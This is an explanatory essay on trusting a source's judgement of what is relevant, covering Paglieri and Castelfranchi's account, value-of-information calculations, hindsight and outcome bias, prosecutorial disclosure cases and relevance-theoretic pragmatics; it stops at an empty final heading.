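# Trusting a source to judge what is relevant before its relevance can be checked

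## What does it mean to trust a source about what is relevant?

Trusting a source about what is relevant means relying on its unchecked judgement of what matters to the person it informs. A patient relies in this way on a doctor to decide which side effects to mention, and a newspaper reader relies on an editor to decide which of the day's events to print. Philosophers and computer scientists have written a great deal about whether sources tell the truth, but much less about trust in their judgement of relevance. Fabio Paglieri and Cristiano Castelfranchi treated this trust as a separate problem in *Trust in Relevance* (2012).

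Information is relevant to someone if it bears on one of their goals or interests. It can be irrelevant even when its source passes the two tests that, by Paglieri and Castelfranchi's account, almost every model of trust in sources applied at the time. These are correctness (if the source reports p, p is true) and completeness (if p is true, the source reports p). Suppose someone asks a friend for a fancy dinner recipe, and the friend replies that the weather in Bali today is perfect for a day at the beach. If this is true and leaves out nothing about the weather there that matters to bathers, the friend passes both tests. The answer is still worthless to someone who has a dinner to cook and can't reach Bali by the afternoon, and that person will probably ask somebody else next time.

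The Bali answer is unusual in that the asker sees at once that it is irrelevant. Paglieri and Castelfranchi concede that if relevance were always this obvious, people would need trust only to decide whom to consult, because they could judge the answer's relevance themselves. But people tend to consult sources that know more than they do, and a doctor or teacher often knows better than the patient or pupil both what the facts are and which ones matter.

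Trusting a source about what is relevant is a case of what philosophers call epistemic dependence, which means needing other people in order to know, or reasonably believe, something one cannot check alone. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without possessing the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that a layman can rationally believe a claim if he has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if the layman could never carry out the expert's inquiry or follow its results. Hardwig points out that anyone who denies this must accept that people's beliefs become less rational as their culture learns more, since each person can check a smaller share of what bears on those beliefs. A person who tried to think everything through alone would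 end up with crude and untested opinions, and a person who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is still relying on experts. Hardwig also holds that the layman's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the expert knows what he is talking about. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this last point but accepts that laymen depend on experts.

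Hardwig's formula applies once someone has raised p. A patient who defers to a cardiologist about whether a drug is dangerous has usually also relied on a doctor to bring up the drug. So the layman depends on experts to choose what to tell him, as well as to judge whether it is true. But while he has nothing to contribute in physics, he knows a good deal about what matters to him, since he knows at least some of his own goals, which the source has to guess.

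Not every judgement of relevance requires trust. In a second paper, *Trust, relevance, and arguments* (2014), Paglieri and Castelfranchi look at debates, where all parties have heard what went before. The parties can typically judge for themselves whether an argument bears on the question, and "trust me, this is relevant" is a poor reply to someone who doubts it. A judge may let a lawyer continue after an objection, but only if the lawyer promises to show the relevance soon. It is often harder to see whether a premise supports its conclusion. Most people who are told that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird will accept that Tweety can probably fly, without checking whether the general rule is a good guide to Tweety's species.

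### Relevance and goals

Paglieri and Castelfranchi use "goal" broadly, for needs, desires, tasks and worries alike. Their definition draws on their earlier work about how a desire becomes an intention and then an action, a process that depends on beliefs at every stage. A piece of information is relevant to a goal if and only if it could become a belief that supports some step in this process. They list nine steps, and for somebody who might travel to Naples the news that qualifies is very mixed:

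| Step in processing the goal | News that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Activating the right goal at the right time | A cousin in Naples is getting married on Saturday |
| Judging whether the goal is already achieved, will come about by itself, or is impossible | No trains or coaches are running |
| Seeing that the outcome depends on oneself | Nobody else has booked the ticket |
| Detecting conflicts between goals | There is an exam on the same day |
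| Choosing between goals | The exam has a second sitting in June |
| Forming or selecting a plan | The train is faster than the coach |
| Acting, on the assumption that conditions are right | The train leaves from platform 16 |
| Recognising success or failure, and stopping or trying again | This station is Naples |
| Understanding why things turned out as they did | Ten minutes was too short for the connection |

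Relevance depends little on a shared topic. The date of an exam is relevant to the trip even though it isn't about trains or Naples. In an example from the 2014 paper, people are debating whether the moon affects the tides, and someone remarks that a full moon looks lovely over the sea at high tide. The remark is on topic but contributes nothing to the debate.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi claim that the set of beliefs supporting a goal is neither infinite nor vague. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the first step alone admits anything that might give the person a new goal, which is a great deal. Later in the paper, they also leave open whether a working system could easily match goals to information. Their definition specifies what kind of fact makes information relevant, but it gives a source no quick way to find such facts.

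Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, had offered a definition built on questions. Floridi (2008), in *Understanding Epistemic Relevance*, starts from the simplest version: information is relevant to a person if that person has asked a question and the information answers it. "The train to London leaves at 13.15" is relevant to Mary if she asked about trains. But this makes everything irrelevant that Mary did not think to ask, so Floridi next multiplies two probabilities, the chance that she asks and the chance that the information is an adequate answer:

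relevance = P(she asks) × P(the answer is adequate)

Relevance now comes in degrees, but this creates a new problem. Suppose Mary's meeting is off and there is a 5% chance that she will think to ask. A perfect answer then gets a relevance of only 0.05, although the news matters a great deal to her. Floridi therefore replaces the chance that she asks with the chance that she would ask if she were suitably informed. But if she already knew that the meeting was off, she would have no need to ask. His last revision therefore supposes that she learns only that there may be news about the schedule. She would surely then ask what had changed, so the cancellation counts as highly relevant.

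Floridi thinks that "I didn't tell you because you didn't ask" is a disingenuous excuse. If Peter knows that his friend Mary has lost her job and that nobody has told her, he has at least a prima facie duty to tell her, or to let her know that something may have happened.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi find Floridi's account needlessly roundabout. Mary would ask because the answer bears on something she wants, so they would define relevance by what she wants. Castelfranchi (2016), in *Knowledge itself is power (Francis Bacon)*, similarly criticizes Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication, which in his view leaves out action and goals. Allo, in *Relevant Information and Relevant Questions*, also finds problems in Floridi's analysis but tries to improve it, and he emphasizes the ability to ask the right questions. The two definitions seem to differ over that ability. They mostly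 agree about a person who would open the envelope. If he would leave it sealed because he does not care about the subject or cannot see what it has to do with him, its contents are less relevant on Floridi's account, while Paglieri and Castelfranchi can say that they still matter to him.

### Why relevance is not usefulness

Paglieri and Castelfranchi hold that information can be relevant to a goal without advancing it. Otherwise, good news would always be more relevant than bad. For someone who wants to go hiking tomorrow, a forecast of rain is as relevant as a forecast of sun, even though rain would spoil the plan and sun would favour it.

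That ranking would do damage if people examine the most relevant items first and stop as soon as they find one credible enough to believe, which the two authors consider realistic. The hiker would look at the sunny forecast, find it credible and never get to the better evidence for rain. Flattery would be rewarded, and sources that compete for attention would learn to pass on only pleasant things.

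A defender of usefulness can answer that news helps through its actual effects, whether or not it is pleasant. The rain forecast saves the hiker from getting soaked on a mountain. This is a good answer, but it implies that a false report is generally irrelevant. Floridi accepts this, saying that for someone whose train leaves at 13.15, being told 14.25 is at best a nuisance. Paglieri and Castelfranchi prefer to leave open whether a false report can be relevant.

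Their second argument concerns a safe. If only one code opens it, that code is very valuable to a person who wants it open. If a thousand codes open it, each is worth much less but is just as relevant. Arithmetic supports the claim about value. On a lock with 10,000 possible codes, a person trying them at random without repeats needs about 5,000 attempts on average when one code works, and about ten when a thousand do. Being told a working code saves hours in the first case and a minute or so in the second, though the person would use it at the same point in the plan in both. The claim that the codes are equally relevant rests on intuition, and someone who measures relevance in degrees may not share it. Still, the distinction is worth keeping, because the value of information depends on what else the recipient knows or could easily find out, and a source can judge correctly that something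 bears on a person's plans without knowing any of that.

### What people want and what is good for them

Relevance is always relative to a person, but Paglieri and Castelfranchi insist that this does not make it a matter of opinion. Information is subjectively relevant if it bears on what a person currently wants, and objectively relevant if it bears on what is in fact good for that person, whether or not the person knows or cares. The location of the nearest McDonald's is subjectively relevant to somebody who wants a hamburger. Nutritional facts are objectively relevant to somebody who eats too many hamburgers, even if he would rather not hear them. Teenagers who spend their evenings drinking and gaming may sincerely see no relevance in a parent's speech about homework, even if it bears on what is good for them.

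In another of their examples, by contrast, the person's goal is sound, but his planning leaves out one way of reaching it. A traveller is deciding between the train and the plane to Rome when someone mentions that John will not be using his car all week. The traveller takes this for small talk, though he could borrow the car. He had good reason to leave cars out of his planning, since he owns none, his friends can rarely spare theirs for long, and a rental would cost too much.

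The two authors treat both as cases where a person's sense of relevance goes wrong, but the cases require different things of a source. Someone who explains about John's car can expect thanks, because the traveller will recognise the connection as soon as he hears it. Bringing up the nutritional facts assumes a view of what the eater should want, and the eater may understand every word and still disagree. A person who trusts a source's judgement of relevance may be relying on it to see connections they have missed or to judge what is good for them, and they might reasonably trust it to do the first but not the second.

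### Four parts of trust in relevance

Trust in a source is rarely all or nothing. The logician Robert Demolombe had separated six properties that a person may trust in a source, and Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, define them as links between what the source says, what it believes and what is true. Each kind of trust is a belief about one such link. Trust in sincerity, for example, is

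Bel_i (Inf_j,i p → Bel_j p)

which reads: person i believes that if source j informs i of p, then j believes p. Such trust is specific to p, so a patient may trust a doctor about one diagnosis and not about another.

Four of the properties are basic. A sincere source believes what it says, and a competent source believes only what is true. Together, sincerity and competence give validity: if the source says p, p is true. A vigilant source believes everything that is true, and a cooperative source says everything it believes. Together, vigilance and cooperativity give completeness: if p is true, the source says p. The four basic properties can fail separately, so a patient may be sure that a doctor can recognise cancer and still not believe her when she says there is none, because he suspects her of sparing him bad news. Demolombe (2024) still used all six properties in *Confiance dans l'information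 transmise par une séquence d'agents*, a study of information that reaches a person through a chain of others.

None of the six mentions what the recipient needs. Paglieri and Castelfranchi supply a counterpart for each of the basic four:

| Demolombe, on truth | Paglieri and Castelfranchi, on relevance |
| --- | --- |
| Sincerity: if the source reports p, it believes p | Pertinence: if the source reports p, it believes p is relevant to the recipient |
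| Competence: if the source believes p, p is true | Understanding: if the source believes p is relevant to the recipient, it is |
| Vigilance: if p is true, the source believes p | Knowledgeability: if p is relevant to the recipient, the source has information about it |
| Cooperativity: if the source believes p, it reports p | Sharing: if the source has information about a relevant p, it reports it |

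They then drop two of the originals, vigilance and cooperativity. Vigilance requires a source to know every fact, which no source can do and no recipient would want. Cooperativity requires it to report everything it believes, which is more than anyone could listen to. They replace these with knowledgeability and sharing, which together make up a more sensible completeness, in which a good source knows what matters to the recipient and passes it on. Sincerity and competence stay, and with pertinence and understanding they make up a fuller validity, in which what the source says is both true and relevant.

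Their example of a ticket clerk illustrates all four parts. A tourist at the station in Rome asks the price of a ticket to Naples. The clerk tells him that it costs 10 euros and adds that he must hurry, because the next train now leaves from platform 16 in five minutes. If he runs for platform 16, he is assuming that she mentioned it because she thought it mattered to him, not just to make conversation (pertinence), and that she was right to think he wants to get to Naples soon (understanding). If he is leaving the day after tomorrow, what she said about the platform is true and well meant but of no use to him. He also relies on her to know about such changes (knowledgeability) and to mention them without being asked (sharing). He has little time to check any of this before the train leaves.

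Paglieri and Castelfranchi call what she does over-answering, and they think a good source does it routinely. Sometimes the question itself is irrelevant, as when the tourist asks where to find a timetable and learns that the railway staff are on strike. They admit that a malicious source could over-answer to confuse someone. They guess, without offering data, that this is much rarer than helpful over-answering.

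As the table defines it, understanding rules out false alarms but not misses. Whatever the clerk thinks relevant to the tourist is relevant to him, but she may overlook other things that are. Suppose she knows about the platform and would gladly help, but says nothing because it never occurs to her that he might be travelling today. The four definitions count this as a failure of sharing, just as if she had kept quiet out of spite. It seems better to define understanding as the ability to tell what the recipient needs to know, which covers both errors, and the discussion of omissions appears to use the word that way.

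### Omissions

Suppose the clerk says only "10 euros" and the tourist misses his train. He may well feel that she left something out. A definition of omission that mentions only truth would count everything else she knows as left out, from when the trains to Milan leave to what she had for breakfast. Every answer anyone gave would then contain thousands of omissions, and calling something an omission would no longer imply a fault.

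Paglieri and Castelfranchi conclude that omissions can be identified only by considering relevance. A source omits something when it fails to pass on information that it knows and the recipient needs. Leaving out what the recipient doesn't need is harmless and even helpful, since it saves the recipient from having to sort through it. A clerk who had not heard about the platform, and could not have, gave an incomplete answer but omitted nothing. A clerk who had heard about it either failed to understand that it mattered to the tourist, or understood and dishonestly kept it to herself. The tourist on the platform cannot tell which of these three clerks he dealt with.

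Because the definition depends on relevance, it is also open to dispute when a person's wants and interests differ. A passer-by who directs a hungry person to the nearest McDonald's without mentioning nutrition has omitted nothing relevant to what that person currently wants, though perhaps something relevant to their health. Most people would not blame him, but they might well blame a doctor who did the same.

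## Why is relevance often visible only after one has acted?

A person can ask whether information is relevant before receiving it, after receiving it but before acting, or after seeing the outcome, and the answer can be unclear for a different reason each time. Before receiving the information, they don't know what they will learn. Once they have it, they may not see how it relates to their plans, or may lack another fact that would make it matter. After acting, they know the outcome, but it may have been due to luck, and they often can't tell what would have happened without the information.

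Paglieri and Castelfranchi observe that people often realise only after the event whether information was relevant to them. They think this is why relevance, like truth, requires trust. But the outcome can also mislead, and some questions about information are easier to answer from what a person knows before acting.

### What a message is worth before it arrives

We can often work out the value of hearing a message before it arrives. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts an example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. A photographer has to decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town, where he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. His decision should depend on how likely fine weather is, how much he would gain by going if it is fine, and how much he would lose by going if it rains.

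Suppose a hiker is in the same position. The probability of rain is 0.3. A dry hike is worth 10 to her, a wet one −10, and a day at home 2. Going is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, which is more than the 2 she would get at home, so without further information she goes. She would stay at home only if the probability of rain were above 0.4.

Now suppose she can hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the day turns out wet or dry. Over 100 such days, she can expect this:

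| Forecast | Weather | Days | What she does | Result | Result without the forecast | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | Dry | 56 | Hikes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Dry | Wet | 6 | Hikes | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Rain | Wet | 24 | Stays at home | 2 | −10 | +12 |
| Rain | Dry | 14 | Stays at home | 2 | 10 | −8 |

It rains on 24 of the 38 days with a rain warning, or 63%, so she does better staying home on those days. After a dry forecast, the chance of rain is only about 10%, so she goes. Her average result rises from 4 to 5.76.

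The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when one decides with the information instead of without it. For this forecast it is 5.76 − 4 = 1.76. If the units were euros, she should pay up to 1.76 euros for it. A perfect forecast would be worth 3.6, since she would then hike on all the dry days and none of the wet ones. A forecast that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a rain warning would raise the chance of rain to just 39%, and she would go anyway. That forecast is still relevant to her plan, even though it would never change what she does.

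### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected result. Torsell sets out the proof, which turns on a simple inequality:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here j is an act the person could choose, k is something they might find out, and f(j, k) is the probability of finding k multiplied by the expected result of act j given that finding. The person picks the best act for each finding on the left side, but has to pick one act for all findings on the right.

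For the hiker, hiking contributes 5 on days with a dry forecast and −1 on days with a rain warning, while staying at home contributes 1.24 and 0.76. If she hears the forecast, she can hike on the dry-forecast days and stay at home on the others, which gives 5 + 0.76 = 5.76. If she doesn't, she gets 5 − 1 = 4 by always hiking or 1.24 + 0.76 = 2 by always staying at home. The left side can't be smaller than the right because someone who has heard the forecast can still do whatever they would have done without it. The two sides are equal only when one act is at least as good as any other whatever the person finds out, as with the 60% forecast.

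Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell shows that Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and that Hosiasson had argued for one in the paper that discusses the photographer.

The theorem applies only when getting the evidence takes no money, time or effort, and when the person updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the act with the highest expected result. Finding out must also not change how good the acts are or how likely each state of the world is. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, describes several cases in which someone can reasonably prefer not to know. In the simplest, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and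 could first look up who the novel's villain is. She would rather not, because this would spoil the novel and leave her with the biography, which she likes less.

In another case, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would pick with no evidence about either, and puts a dollar in that box. If the prediction is reliable, the person can expect to get the dollar by just picking. Someone who has looked inside the boxes then offers a note naming the one with the dollar, and the person is 90% sure the note is right. If the person reads the note, they will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

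The post concludes that Good's theorem is false as usually stated. One could instead say that the information in these cases has a hidden downside or, as a comment under the post suggests, that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. The choice between these descriptions matters little to someone who wants advice, because a friend who knows the novel's ending should keep it to herself whichever description is right.

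The time it takes to listen matters more in practice, because nobody could read every true statement that has some small chance of changing their plans. Working out what a message is worth before hearing it also requires knowing what the possible messages are. The hiker knows that the forecast will be either rain or dry, and how often each turns out right. But the traveller choosing between the train and the plane to Rome never considered that someone might tell him about John's free car, so he could not have worked out what that news was worth.

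In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described the difficulty this creates for a market in information, now known as Arrow's paradox. A buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until they have it, but once they have it, they have no reason to pay. The hiker largely escapes the problem, since she can agree to pay up to 1.76 without hearing the forecast. But suppose an acquaintance offers to sell the traveller, for 20 euros, something that will change how he gets to Rome. If the acquaintance describes it well enough for the traveller to value it, the traveller no longer needs to buy it. Patents ease the problem for inventors, who can show an invention to a buyer and still charge for its use, but nobody can patent the news that a friend's car is free. Since the traveller can't yet judge the information, he can only judge the source, by asking what the acquaintance's tips are usually like.

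### Between hearing and acting

Even after the traveller has heard about the car, he may miss its link to his journey. If he does see that a car could take him to Rome, he may not know whether John lends his car to anyone. Similarly, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin may read that a painkiller contains ibuprofen and think nothing of it, because she doesn't know that taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. Both have a relevant fact but lack the premise that would show why it is relevant.

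People know that they miss such links. According to Paglieri and Castelfranchi, someone who hears an apparently irrelevant remark often assumes that it is relevant and searches for a reason why. How hard they search depends on who made the remark. If the traveller trusts his friend to say things that matter, he will wonder why she brought up John's car, and he will probably work it out. If he thinks she is a chatterbox, he will take the remark as more chatter. So a person's trust in a source partly determines whether they ever discover that the source was right. Paglieri and Castelfranchi recognise the danger that a trusting listener with enough imagination can find relevance in a remark that has none. They leave open where the habit stops being sensible and becomes wishful thinking.

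If the recipient does see the link, they can put a value on the news before acting on it. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define the value of a piece of news that moves a person's belief from q to p as

v(p, q) = Eₚ[u(a*(p))] − Eₚ[u(a*(q))]

where u is the result of an act, a*(p) is the best act given belief p, and a*(q) is the best act given the old belief q. The subscript means that the new belief supplies the probabilities for both terms. In words, the person asks how much better their new choice is than their old one, judged by what they now believe.

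After a rain warning, the hiker thinks hiking would be worth −2.63 on average and staying at home 2, so the warning has a value of 4.63. After a dry forecast she does what she would have done anyway, so its value is 0. Warnings come on 38% of days, so the value of the forecast in advance is 38% of 4.63, or 1.76. By this measure news can never have a negative value, because the act someone chooses after the news can't look worse to them, given what they now believe, than the act they would have chosen without it. Frankel and Kamenica also describe v as the highest price the person could have paid for the news without regretting it.

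Frankel and Kamenica call this value ex post because the news has already arrived. But the hiker has not yet acted and does not know what the weather will be, so her judgement is still ex ante in the sense used so far. They also say that v measures a piece of news in isolation, and that other information can raise or lower its value. For the patient on warfarin, the label on the painkiller has a value of 0 until somebody tells her about the bleeding.

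### Can listeners see relevance for themselves?

One might object that these cases are unusual, and that people can normally tell at once whether what they hear is relevant. Paglieri and Castelfranchi partly accept this, allowing that relevance may be easier to see than truth in most cases. In their 2014 paper on arguments, they distinguish two kinds of relevance, and the objection is much stronger for one than for the other. External relevance is how a whole argument bears on the matter under discussion. Internal relevance is how a premise bears on the conclusion it is meant to support.

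One of Paglieri and Castelfranchi's examples of external relevance is set in a hospital. Mr Smith, who has incurable cancer, wants to come off life support, and his wife disagrees. When doctors, staff and family meet to decide what to do, one doctor brings up the national debt and the cost of keeping such patients in intensive care. Another replies that this has little to do with whether to grant Mr Smith's request. Everyone present knows what question the meeting has to settle, so, as in most debates, nobody has to take the remark's relevance on trust. Paglieri and Castelfranchi note an exception. When a speaker attacks the views of someone who isn't there, the listeners may have to trust the speaker that the absent person holds those views.

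Internal relevance is harder to check. In the argument about Tweety, the rule that most birds fly is a poor guide if Tweety is a penguin, and a listener who doesn't know the species can't tell whether it is. In another example, someone argues that *Psittacula krameri* is short-lived because all butterflies are. A trusting listener will fill in the missing premise that *Psittacula krameri*, which is actually a parakeet, is a butterfly. Paglieri and Castelfranchi point out that the Latin name makes this mistake easy, and that the same argument about the "Be-Pop-A-Lula" would fool far fewer people.

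Paglieri and Castelfranchi suspect that ordinary arguments often require this kind of trust, because people seldom bother to make an argument whose premises obviously support its conclusion. They say that this is an empirical claim, and they offer no data for it.

They make a stronger point with a variation on the Tweety example in which the speaker knew all along that Tweety was an eagle. The conclusion is then true and the premises support it, but Paglieri and Castelfranchi think the listener would feel cheated, since the speaker could have said that eagles typically fly. The listener had assumed that the speaker was giving the best evidence available, and could not have discovered from the argument itself that this assumption was false.

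So the objection is largely right about debates, but much weaker when someone consults a source that knows more than they do. A patient can often tell that what the doctor mentioned is relevant, but not whether it was the most relevant thing the doctor knew. If she has missed something, she may first learn of it from the outcome.

### Judging information by what happened

The outcome reveals things that nobody could know in advance, but it also depends on luck. On 14 of the hiker's 38 days with a rain warning (37%), the weather turns out dry. She stays home for a result of 2 when she could have had 10, so the warning leaves her 8 worse off. On the other 24 days, it saves her from a wet hike and leaves her 12 better off. The value of 4.63 that she put on a warning before acting is the average of these two results, weighted by how likely they are.

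The two ways of judging the warning are therefore compatible. Given what she knew, she was right to stay at home on all 38 days, even though she would have done better to ignore the warning on 14 of them. If she counted those 14 warnings as irrelevant or harmful, she might stop listening to a forecast that is worth having.

On the six days with a dry forecast and wet weather, the forecast made no difference by either measure, since she would have gone hiking without it. Yet these are her worst days, and she will probably be angriest with the forecaster when she comes home soaked.

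The hiker can look out of the window and see what she missed, but people often can't observe what would have happened had they acted differently. A patient who declines a drug after hearing about a side effect will never learn whether she would have suffered from it, or how much the drug would have helped. Researchers who estimate the value of information routinely face this problem. Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 203* considers how one could value a better hurricane forecast after a storm, for instance by counting the lives it saved through earlier evacuations. That count depends on an estimate of how many people would have died with the older forecast, which nobody observed. To judge information by its results, one therefore needs to know what would have happened without it as well as what did happen.

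### Hindsight and outcome bias

People also misremember how things looked before the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in experiments first published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes the best-known task. Students read an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Four groups each heard that a different outcome had occurred, and a fifth heard nothing.

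Fischhoff found that people who had heard an outcome judged it to have been more likely, whether or not it had actually happened. Hearing the outcome also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. For example, a reader who believes that the British beat the Gurkhas might pick out British discipline, while one who believes that the Gurkhas won might pick out their knowledge of the hills. The participants were largely unaware of the effect. In two further experiments, people overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and what other people had known without it.

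The last result matters for anyone who blames a source. After the tourist misses his train to Naples, the change of platform seems like the one thing the ticket clerk should have mentioned. He may well overestimate how obvious its relevance was to her when he had asked only for the price. So when relevance seems to become visible after the event, this may be partly because the person's memory of how things looked before has changed.

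Researchers have since found hindsight bias in many settings, and warning people about it does little to reduce it. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original experiments, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, about what people think they would have known. It therefore gives little direct support to his finding about relevance, which came from the first experiment.

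A related bias leads some people to judge a decision by its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. In the first study, 20 participants rated pairs of medical decisions that differed only in whether the treatment succeeded. Almost half rated the decision higher when it had turned out well. Most of the others rated both the same, and a handful rated the one that had turned out badly higher. The participants saw both versions, so they could have noticed that the decisions were the same.

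The original study had only twenty participants, but a preregistered online replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), also found that outcomes affect ratings of decision quality.

Outcomes can still help people judge their sources. Baron and Hershey made sure the students knew they had all the information available to the person deciding, so they could learn nothing more about that person's judgement from the outcome. But the hiker can't see the forecaster's data, so a dry day after a rain warning is weak evidence that the forecaster isn't very good. The bias lies in treating one bad result as conclusive.

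### What prosecutors have to disclose

American courts have had to decide whether to judge the relevance of evidence as it looked before the trial or as it looks after a conviction. Before a trial, prosecutors choose which of the evidence in their files to give the defence. If they withhold something and the jury convicts, a court may later have to decide whether it mattered.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a murder but said that his companion, Donald Boblit, had done the killing. His lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements, and the prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the right to due process if they withhold requested evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Brady got a new hearing on his punishment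 only, because the confession was not material to his guilt. Under Maryland law he was guilty of first-degree murder whichever of the two had done the killing.

In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the prosecution had not told the defence that the two main witnesses against Hughes Bagley had signed contracts under which a federal agency would pay them for information. The Supreme Court decided that withheld evidence is material only if there is a "reasonable probability" that the trial would have ended differently if the defence had received it.

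The *Bagley* test is far more demanding than the ordinary legal test of relevance. Paglieri and Castelfranchi quote Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable and that fact is of consequence in the case. A lawyer can apply this rule before a trial. Under *Bagley*, a court has to compare the trial that took place with one that never did, much as an analyst might estimate how many people would have died with a worse hurricane forecast. The judges also know that the jury convicted. If hindsight bias affects them as it affects other people, the conviction may look more inevitable than it was, and the withheld evidence less important.

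Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented in *Bagley*, objected that the test requires prosecutors to predict how a piece of evidence would affect a trial that has not begun, usually without knowing what the defence will argue. A prosecutor who wants a conviction may too easily decide that an awkward document would make no difference. Marshall would have required prosecutors to hand over everything in their files that might reasonably be considered favourable to the defence.

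The Court kept the test, but in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) it explained that judges must weigh all the withheld evidence together rather than item by item. This addresses one reason relevance is missed, since a document that looks trivial alone may matter a great deal beside another. But prosecutors still make the first selection, and the defence lawyer, who knows best what would help the accused, hasn't seen the file.

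## What justifies accepting a relevance judgement in advance?

A listener has to make an effort to listen before knowing what it will bring. A patient who gets a leaflet with her pills has to read it to find out whether any of it concerns her, so by reading it she already relies a little on the source's judgement of relevance. Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that communication takes some effort from both sides, and that neither is likely to make that effort without expecting something in return. The speaker expects to change what the listener thinks or does, and the listener expects to learn something true and relevant.

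### The presumption of relevance

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson claim that every overt act of communication carries a presumption of its own relevance. Someone who stops a passer-by and starts to speak is asking for attention, and so implies that what follows will be worth it. In *‘Optimal relevance’ as a pragmatic criterion*, Mazzarella describes this as a presumption that the message is both relevant enough to be worth the listener's effort and the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's abilities and preferences.

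Sperber and Wilson measure relevance by effects on belief rather than by goals. A message is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes and the less work it takes to understand. "The train leaves at 3.40" is more relevant than "the train leaves twenty minutes before four" because it gives the same time and is easier to understand. The presumption of relevance matters on either definition, because the speaker is claiming that the listener will gain something from the effort of understanding.

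The second part is weaker than it sounds. A speaker's abilities include what they know, and Mazzarella counts a wish to withhold information among their preferences. The ticket clerk who knows the platform has changed but would rather not say so can answer "10 euros" and still satisfy the presumption. So even a listener who could be sure the presumption was true would learn little about what the speaker had left out.

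Listeners don't have to accept the presumption of relevance. As Sperber and colleagues point out, the speaker may not know or care what is relevant to the listener. But the presumption still helps the listener work out what the speaker means. In one of their examples, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Almost everyone has some money, so Andy takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, since otherwise the remark would hardly be worth making. He can understand this and still think Joan is an underpaid junior academic. Sperber and colleagues call his attitude a "stance of trust" and stress that it is tentative. Andy interprets the remark as something that would be relevant to him if he believed it, but he still has to decide whether to believe it.

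### Three ways to interpret a speaker

How much a listener trusts the speaker also affects what they take the speaker to mean. Sperber (1994), in *Understanding verbal understanding*, distinguished three strategies of interpretation, which Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, sets out as follows:

| Strategy | What the listener assumes about the speaker | The listener settles on the first meaning that |
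| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive optimism | Competent and benevolent | is relevant enough to the listener |
| Cautious optimism | Benevolent, but perhaps not competent | the speaker might have thought would be relevant enough |
| Sophisticated understanding | Perhaps neither | the speaker might have thought would *seem* relevant enough |

Competence here includes knowing what is on the listener's mind, so it overlaps with what Paglieri and Castelfranchi call understanding.

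Mazzarella illustrates the strategies with a couple, Carol and John, who are at a party while a babysitter looks after their child. The babysitter normally leaves at midnight. At half past eleven Carol says, "It's late." John is worrying about a delivery that should have come that day, but Carol knows nothing about it. If he is a naive optimist, he will think she means the delivery is late. If he is a cautious optimist, he will realise she can't have meant that, and will think of the babysitter.

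In Sperber's original version, Carol has arranged for the babysitter to stay until one, but she is bored and wants John to believe they have to go home. John has found out about the arrangement. Both kinds of optimist would misunderstand her, reasoning that she knows the babysitter is staying and so must mean something else, perhaps that they will miss the last train. John can work out what she means only if he allows that she may be trying to deceive him.

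Naive optimism can also lead a listener to infer news that the speaker did not intend. Mary tells Peter, who loves Iris Murdoch's novels, that Murdoch's new book is in the shops, but Peter has already bought it. If he assumes that Mary always tells him things he needs to know, he will conclude that there must be an even newer one. A more cautious listener would realise that Mary doesn't know he has it.

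Sperber thought that optimism is good enough for much everyday conversation, which takes place between people who know each other and mean well. When optimism fails, he thought, a competent listener turns to the sophisticated strategy. Mazzarella replies that listeners need not wait for a failure. They may be on their guard from the start and trust the speaker only if they find no reason for doubt.

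### Evidence of reliability or default trust

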